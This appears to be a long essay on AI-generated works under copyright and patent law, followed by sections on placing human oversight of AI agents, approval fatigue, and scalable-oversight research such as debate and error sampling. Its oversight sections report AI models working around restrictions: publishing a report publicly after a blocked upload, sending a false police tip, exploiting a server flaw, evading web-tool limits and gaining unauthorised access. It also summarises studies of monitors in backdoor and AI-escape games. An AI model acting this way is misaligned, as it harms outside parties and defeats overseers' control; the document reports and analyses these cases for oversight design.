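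The courts have settled only the easiest of these cases. Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). The denial leaves the ruling in place but doesn't decide how much a human author must do. *Allen v. Perlmutter* may help answer that question. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that Allen was still asking a federal court in July to overturn the refusal to register his work.

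Lemley (2024) argues in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that creativity will increasingly lie in asking the right questions. That fits poorly with copyright, which protects expression, not ideas. American copyright also won't always protect the value of selection. Someone who finds the one good picture among 2,500 has done something useful, but under the Copyright Office's rule, anyone may copy that picture.

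Copyright rules for machine-generated works differ between countries. Britain's 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. In TechnoLlama's view, All the Music's melodies would have copyright in Britain and Ireland but not in the rest of Europe. All the Music asks whether an international treaty, the Berne Convention, would then force the United States to recognise that copyright. It probably would not, because the treaty generally requires a country to treat foreign works like its own, so American courts would still require a human author. Even a British copyright would not stop someone from creating the same melody independently.

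India's copyright office refused to register a work that named Thaler's AI system DABUS as its author after the applicant would not amend the authorship details (Thyagarajan, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion because the user's prompts and settings reflected personal aesthetic choices. A picture made with prompts alone could therefore be protected by copyright in China but not in the United States.

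### Whether publishing every idea can block a patent

Publishing everything has a better chance against patents, because an earlier publication, which lawyers call prior art, can defeat a patent even if the inventor never saw it. The artist Alexander Reben started All Prior Art to make ideas unpatentable and to pre-empt patent trolls, companies that make money by suing over patents. His program recombines text from American patents and patent applications and publishes the results.

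Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art*, a law firm's post, gives the generation speed as about 36,000 texts a minute and calls most of the texts gibberish. By March 2022 there were more than 570 million, which would take about 11 days to generate at that speed. Schneider (2022), in *Procedurally Generated Prior Art*, reprints one that begins with a wearable device with a detachable battery strap, then describes a soil treatment and ends with the crimping of a battery case.

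Jacob Schneider argues that machine-generated texts meet the Patent Act's requirements for prior art. The act denies a patent to an invention that was already in a printed publication or otherwise available to the public. It doesn't require a human to have written the publication, but the courts' tests are harder to pass.

To decide whether a document counts as a printed publication, courts ask whether interested people in the field could have found it with reasonable effort. A single catalogued doctoral thesis in a German university library met this test in 1986, but student theses that a college had filed only by author's name failed it in 1989. The title of Schneider's example is a timestamp for 20 April 2016 followed by a random code, so it wouldn't help anyone searching for a battery strap. Full-text search makes the text easier to find, but mainly for a lawyer who already knows the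 patent's wording.

A single document defeats a patent for lack of novelty only if it also describes every element of the claimed invention in the claimed combination. Schneider's example mentions a battery strap and a soil treatment but doesn't describe a device that uses both. A lawyer can combine documents to supply the missing description only when arguing that the invention was obvious.

The document must also be enabling, meaning that a skilled person could make the invention from it without undue experimentation, so naming a thing is not enough. However, the law professor Dennis Crouch explained on the patent blog Patently-O in 2024 that courts presume publications are enabling. They first applied this presumption to patents and extended it to all publications in 2012. An applicant who disagrees has to provide evidence. Reben's program produces a text in less than two milliseconds,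 but an applicant might need days of an expert's time to show that the invention described in it wouldn't work.

An exhaustive list has already blocked a patent. In *In re Gleave* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the rejection of an application for short DNA strands because an earlier document had listed every 15-letter stretch of a gene, more than 1,400 in all, and skilled chemists could make any strand on the list from its sequence. The document didn't have to show that the strands were useful. A list of predicted crystals is less likely to block a patent, because chemists can know a crystal's structure without knowing how to make it, as the A-Lab's unsuccessful syntheses showed.

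According to Schneider, no federal court opinion on prior art had mentioned All Prior Art or its sister project, All the Claims, by March 2022. Language models could make such projects more effective because they can write a coherent description of a whole device. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public fifteen questions about AI, including whether AI-generated text should count as prior art, whether human curation should matter and whether the presumption of enablement should still apply.

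Crouch describes two proposed reforms. Ben Hattenbach and Joshua Glucoft would consider quality, so that a focused set of good disclosures would count more readily than millions of mostly useless ones. Lucas Yordy would count AI text only if it had contributed to public knowledge and been evaluated in some way. Yordy's rule would stop a text that happened to describe an invention, but that nobody had read, from blocking a later inventor who understood why the idea mattered. But it would require proof of who had evaluated a text and when, and it could allow patents on things the public could already read.

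A smaller reform would be to drop the presumption of enablement for machine-written text that nobody has reviewed. Anyone citing the text against a patent would then have to show that a skilled person could make what it describes, so the work of checking would fall on the party that benefits from the text.

### Inventors and obvious inventions

American law also requires a human inventor. In November 2025, the patent office replaced its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The 2024 guidance had borrowed a test for joint inventors, which required the person to have made a significant contribution.

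Selection is also hard to judge in patent law. An engineer who works out a mechanism and uses a model to calculate its dimensions has clearly conceived it, but this is much less clear for someone who only recognised that a model's complete design was good. Under the 2024 guidance, recognising a good output did not necessarily make someone an inventor. Treating the model as a tool like laboratory equipment doesn't settle the question, because such equipment doesn't normally produce complete inventions.

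An invention must also not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in its field. Examiners ask whether such a person would have had a reason to combine earlier ideas and a reasonable expectation of success. In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) considers whether anything could still qualify for a patent if that person had an AI model, which can search distant fields and suggest reasons to combine what it finds. He thinks the patent system can survive. He expects AI to make the results of methodical experiment obvious, but not those of a sudden flash of insight, which he believes AI cannot have.

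That distinction is hard to defend. Under the Patent Act, since 1952, how an inventor arrived at an invention doesn't count against a patent, so an examiner can't require a flash of insight. Recent mathematical results, such as Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, also make it risky to assume that models only combine familiar ideas in predictable ways.

Predictability is a better test. Suppose one compound in 10,000 works and chemists can't rank the candidates. A chemist who finds it may well deserve a patent. But if a commonly used model narrows the search to five compounds, and the five usually include one that works, testing them all looks routine. AI should therefore raise the standard most in fields where its predictions are reliable, and less where success still depends on uncertain experiments.

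Examiners who use AI to judge obviousness must also guard against hindsight. They must judge an invention by what skilled people knew when the inventor applied, but a model trained after that date may have learned about the invention from later articles and products. Perritt asked Claude whether William Shockley's transistor ideas were obvious. A model trained on decades of writing about transistors can't easily judge them as an engineer of the 1940s would have.

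### What to record and what to check

The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and depends heavily on what applicants tell it. Allen's application didn't mention AI, and the office learned he had used it only because the picture had received national press coverage. He then refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, so the office had to judge his control over the picture from a general description.

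An artist who uses AI should keep the original generated image, their own sketches, the prompts and settings, and dated versions that show each change. Rejected options are also worth keeping because they show that the artist had real choices. Invoke recorded Keirsey's edits on video, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (2025) suggests that such a recording may be good evidence of selection and arrangement. The application needs only a brief statement of what the person contributed and which AI-generated parts the claim excludes. A songwriter should keep dated drafts and recordings in case someone later alleges copying, although these can't prove that the songwriter never heard the song they are accused of copying.

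An inventor should record who first thought of each feature of the claimed invention, what the model suggested, and what people changed after testing. Someone who wants to keep an idea free to use should publish one complete description, detailed enough to build from, in a dated and searchable place. This is far more likely to block a patent than publishing a million random combinations.

In a copyright case, a court should first determine which parts of the work a person created and whether those parts qualify for protection, and then whether the defendant copied them. A patent examiner who finds a machine-written text that seems to describe a claimed invention should check its date, whether people in the field could have found it, whether it contains every element of the claim, and whether it would have enabled a skilled person to make the invention. The date is usually the quickest to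 check and enablement the slowest, so the examiner should leave enablement until the text has passed the other tests.

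## Deciding where human oversight is worth most

Human oversight means people decide what an AI system should do, examine what it did, and can correct or stop it. A patent examiner can leave the slowest check until last because many texts fail an earlier one. Someone who oversees AI agents must also decide which drafts, plans and actions to check at all. If the measurability gap widens as Catalini and colleagues expect, people will have time to oversee a shrinking share of what agents do.

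### A rule for placing an hour

A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance the person catches it × loss averted > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $20. A routine draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each one caught saves $50. Checking the draft saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × $50, or $4, so it isn't worth doing. An agent's action, such as a large payment, has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors, but each one caught saves $1 million. Checking the action saves an average of $500, which is 125 times as much as checking the draft, even though the draft is 100 times as likely to be wrong.

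The rule leaves out the cost of rejecting good work. If the reviewer blocks 1% of sound payments and each delay costs $1,000, the check returns about $10 less. This loss hardly matters here, but it can matter when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer. If a reviewer doesn't have time for every worthwhile check, the ones with the highest return per minute should come first.

The loss averted is the difference in cost between catching an error now and dealing with it later. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, restoring it might take $50 of somebody's time. Without a backup, the same mistake might cost $50,000. A person can often review reversible actions afterwards, but has to check irreversible ones beforehand.

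Averages can mislead when a single loss would be ruinous. Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 of those payments a year, and one $1 million loss would bankrupt it. Without checks, the firm has a 63% chance of going bankrupt within the year. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lowers this only to 39%. The check easily pays for itself, but the firm also needs a stronger safeguard, such as a cap on what an agent can spend.

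Errors that surface late do damage for longer. If a wrong price costs a shop $200 a day, catching it today saves $200 if a customer would have complained tomorrow, but $16,000 if nobody would have noticed for 80 days. Such errors are often harder to catch too, so the reviewer may need better evidence as well as more time.

Copies of a model that receive the same instructions can also repeat the same mistake. If the $50 draft is a template for 1,000 letters, and an error costs $50 per letter, checking the template returns $4,000 instead of $4. Checking each letter would cost $20,000.

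### Where a person can step in

| Point of action | What one check covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Everything the agent then does | Problems nobody foresaw |
| Choosing the test | Every candidate the test judges | Failures the test doesn't measure |
| Approving an action | One action, before it happens | Harm that builds up over many small steps |
| Reviewing the result | One finished piece of work | Damage already done |
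| Answering for the outcome | No errors directly, but it gives someone a reason to check | Harm to people who can't make a claim |

Human checks are worth most on goals and tests because one decision there affects a lot of later work. In Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, the scoring program mistakenly did not require a schedule to include all 100 transactions. Someone who spotted the omission in advance could have fixed it once, while a reviewer of results would have had to notice it in each winning program.

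People also seem to look harder at plans than at single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Human approval is most useful before actions that people can't undo. In one case inside the company, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Reviewing the result the next morning would have been too late, because outsiders could already have copied the report.

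Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets an automatic check approve actions in all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review himself. He does this because a bad review takes up other people's time, whereas he can quietly fix a mistake in his own code.

Catalini and colleagues recommend a "sandwich" in which people define the goal, machines do the work, and people certify the result and take responsibility for it. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) quotes Catalini saying that people will be valued for their ability to "steer and stand behind what is created". Because people don't oversee the work while machines are doing it, the sandwich suits reversible work better than work in which a single step can do lasting harm.

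Making someone responsible for an outcome helps only if they can change it. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A manager who signs off on 500 reports a day is in roughly that position. An injured customer can see from the signature whom to sue, but signing doesn't improve the reports.

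### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Putting a person in the loop means requiring someone to approve a machine's output before it takes effect. How much this helps depends on the person's chance of catching an error, which can be surprisingly low.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced readers were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For the least experienced, the figures were 20% and 80%.

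The broadest evidence on human-AI teams is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, while teams did better on tasks that involved creating something.

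A reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time. A reviewer corrects half of its errors, which adds 2.5 percentage points, but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct answers, which subtracts 3.8. Accuracy falls to 93.7%. The experiments in the meta-analysis were published before mid-2023, so they show how people worked with much weaker systems. As AI gets stronger, it outperforms the person working with it more often.

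Later work suggests that the division of labour matters more than whether a person is present. The Swedish trial MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, and an AI system scored the mammograms of about half of them for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Two radiologists read all the other women's mammograms, as is standard. Results published in 2025 showed that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. In line with the rule, the AI-supported group's second readings were reserved for the mammograms where a missed cancer was most likely. However, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which may account for part of the gain.

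Coding agents have produced unusually detailed figures on how often users approve their requests. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 users approved 97% of requests.

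A careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

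By the rule, a check on the $1 million action is worth $170 at a 17% catch rate and $50 at 5%. Putting fifty routine requests before it would therefore reduce its value by $120, on top of the time the requests take. A company that adds approval steps to look careful may end up less safe.

The study also found that human review would have added little to an automatic check. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People blocked only six of the 116 it allowed. At their usual rate they would have blocked about 16, so people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

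These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

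### Finding out sooner

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had given it the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Until then, the police had not known that a model sent the tip. Anthropic had taken more than two months to find out, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

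The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic couldn't count on every recipient to catch a false tip. If a faulty task sent one false tip a day, a team that checked its logs weekly would stop it after at most seven tips, compared with 81 if the team took 81 days.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups this case with others in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal.

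A more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026 but was not found until August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the search used to collect the transcripts left out some with internet access.

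Most of the cases in the October report involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This makes it useful to call in a person right after an action is blocked, when the next action is more likely than usual to be wrong. Claude Code already goes back to asking the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

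Anthropic has moved some of its own checks earlier too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for all internal evaluations. This kind of restriction doesn't require people to review each action, but it also rules out tests that need the real web.

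According to a Korean forum summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits could have prevented some of these failures. For the Philadelphia task, one sentence forbidding the model to submit forms might have been enough. Anthropic adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on clear instructions alone.

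### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for credit or help judges apply the law. A general coding assistant usually falls outside this category, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the approvals in Anthropic's figures.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

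- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second check adds little if one person trusts the other.

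These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

Article 14's requirement that oversight match the risk is close to the rule for deciding where to spend an hour of oversight. But the article doesn't set a minimum catch rate. An employer could train its recruiters about automation bias and give them an override button, and they might still approve nearly everything. To find out whether the oversight is effective, the employer would have to measure how often recruiters catch recommendations it already knows are wrong.

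### Decisions that accuracy does not settle

Under this rule, a person's role is to detect errors. If a machine became accurate enough, almost no human check would be worth making, and following the rule would mean leaving people out. In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making some decisions anyway.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade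 away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control". Anthropic's Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). None of these executives publicly defended government by AI. They disagreed more about one another's motives than about the principle, and all of them sell systems that take over human work. The Straits Times notes that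 Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Axios had cited his remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. Amodei distinguishes an AI system that drives a car from one that runs society. People mostly agree on what counts as a driving mistake, so the rule works there, and insisting on a less accurate human driver would lead to more deaths. But when a town has to choose between a school and a road, residents want different things, so there is no ground truth and the "chance of error" in the rule has no clear meaning.

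Even an accurate prediction of people's choices wouldn't replace letting them choose. Suppose a model could forecast with 99.9% accuracy how the town would vote. The town would still have reason to hold an election, because an election gives the winning side authority, and the losers a reason to accept the result and a chance to reverse it later. The rule doesn't count these benefits, so it would treat the election only as an expensive way to catch a rare error. European data protection law already limits some decisions on grounds other than accuracy. With exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

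Many real decisions fall between driving and voting. One example is a system that scores prisoners for parole while the parole board makes the final decision. If the board approves 97% of the system's recommendations without much thought, the system is governing in practice, even though it seems only to perform a task and nobody voted to let it govern.

Democracies delegate some decisions they could make themselves. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, for example, and can change the law if they dislike how the banks use that power. By analogy, people could legitimately delegate a decision to AI if they chose to do so democratically and could take it back. Taking it back requires people who still know how to make the decision, and Catalini and colleagues expect that kind of experience to shrink. A council that let a model make its planning decisions for twenty years could keep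 the legal right to take them back but have no staff able to make them.

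## Extending human oversight with AI checkers, sampling and audits

A council that keeps people in charge of its planning decisions may still receive more machine-written reports than its staff can read. It can use other models to help check them, or check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods like these, which let people supervise more AI work, or more capable AI, than they could unaided.

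### Helping a weaker judge

Researchers proposed most of the main methods between 2018 and 2024, according to the history in *Confirmation bias* (2025). The methods depend on some part of the checking being easier than the work itself.

A critique model points out possible flaws, so a person only has to decide whether each one is real. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. The method depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as is the case with a reference that doesn't exist. A reviewer who relies on the critique may still miss any flaw it leaves out.

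In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. It works only if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the stories, so the judges may have lacked information more than ability. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters that year, debate had mixed results compared with asking the judge directly.

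People can also break a task into parts small enough to check, on the assumption that the whole is right if every part is. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with competition maths in 2023. A checker trained on people's judgments of each step picked a correct solution to 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. Long tasks need extremely reliable steps, though. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%.

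Weak-to-strong training uses the weaker party as a teacher. A small model labels examples and a larger one trains on the labels, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying the teacher's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran it with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks:

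| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model used as teacher | 79.2% |
| Large model trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The imperfect teachers provided about two-thirds of the gain that correct labels would have given. The students gained most on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. However, these teachers had already trained on each task and started out better at it than their students. A person supervising a more capable model would not have that advantage.

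### When the model outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. They rated each model in both roles using the Elo system from chess, where

guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400)).

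A guard wins half the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then estimated how each rating changes with a model's general ability, using ability scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

They also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so three links with an 80% chance each give 51% overall. The table shows the estimated success of the best chain when the final model is 400 points above the first guard in general ability:

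| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the test with planted faults, greater ability helped the models planting the faults more than those looking for them, mainly because stronger models made more faults that worked, not because they hid them better. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which greater ability helps the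 overseer more than the opponent.

The percentages are extrapolations from simplified games. The researchers instructed the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and the planted faults were often obvious to people. The results are better evidence that oversight gets harder as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in practice. Even a small risk of failure adds up over repeated generations of models. If a company had a 99% chance of overseeing each new generation successfully, the chance that it had never failed would drop to half after 69 generations.

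### Models that share mistakes

A second check raises precision only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among the 71 models in the first set, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among the 349 models in the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models from different developers. Models good enough to serve as checkers are therefore the most likely to share one another's mistakes.

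Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simplified version of the measure, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, they exceed that baseline by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

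AI judges also favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine models they asked to mark answers without seeing the solutions, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, though the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't mark the right answer as correct.

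A check is weaker when the checker shares the generator's errors. Suppose a checker answers each four-option question itself and passes any candidate that matches its answer. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the generator's, it passes about 7% of wrong candidates. If it is equally accurate overall but wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it passes 30%. The check still removes most errors, but far fewer than it would if the errors were independent.

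Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The computing needed for checking is a smaller obstacle. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined verdicts of their 33 checkers, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut computing by up to 99.97%. But a model trained this way can also learn any mistakes the checkers share.

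Real outcomes can correct some of those mistakes. Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write programs that a learned score would rate highly. With a fixed score, the ratings kept rising while the programs' true performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the score with the results of running 10% of the programs, true performance was six times as high as with the fixed score. It was also higher than with updates from a language-model judge on the same budget.

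### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes the overseer makes the mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with a definite, hard-to-guess answer. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

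The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. Training a model on the uncorrected solutions would have taught it to repeat the experts' mistakes.

A disagreement with a capable model is therefore a good reason to recheck both answers, and experts can save time by starting with the disputed cases. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because an expert and a model can make the same mistake, and then nobody has a reason to look again. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

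Astra solved every problem that any of the four other agents solved, so no vote among the five could have beaten Astra alone. A vote could have done worse, since weaker agents sometimes made the same mistake. On one problem, for example, Gemini and GLM both used formulas for five dimensions when the question had four.

### How much a clean sample shows

Sampling needs no AI checker. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean checks, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n:

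| Random checks with no errors | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The bound on the error rate hardly depends on the total number of outputs. Three hundred checks that find no errors give nearly the same bound for a million outputs as for ten thousand, so sampling can keep up with a generator even when reading everything is impossible. But sampling doesn't remove the errors in the outputs nobody checks. An error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 10,000 errors among a million outputs.

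The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the items they check. If they catch only a share r, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, 300 checks that found no errors would rule out only error rates above about 6%. The items must also be chosen at random, and the count has to start again when the model changes. Checking suspicious items first will catch more errors but won't show how common they are, so a team needs to reserve some time for random checks.

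Utah is applying this kind of sampling to medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

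With one prescription per patient, 100 clean reviews would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out one above 0.6%. But a perfect record is unlikely, since Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 1% to 10%. A disagreement also isn't necessarily an error, because two good doctors may choose different creams.

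This evidence may be enough for acne creams, because the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and a poor choice usually does little lasting harm. It wouldn't be enough for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand if misprescribed. The later sampling also has to be large enough to catch new faults quickly. If physicians review ten prescriptions a week, they have only a 40% chance of seeing, in the first week, a fault that affects 5% of prescriptions.

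An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Its first stage, in which a clinician authorises every renewal, was originally due to end after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications now needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups and reviewers had found no errors, the error rate in any one group could still have been as high as about 11%. With 250 in each group, the limit is about 1.2%.

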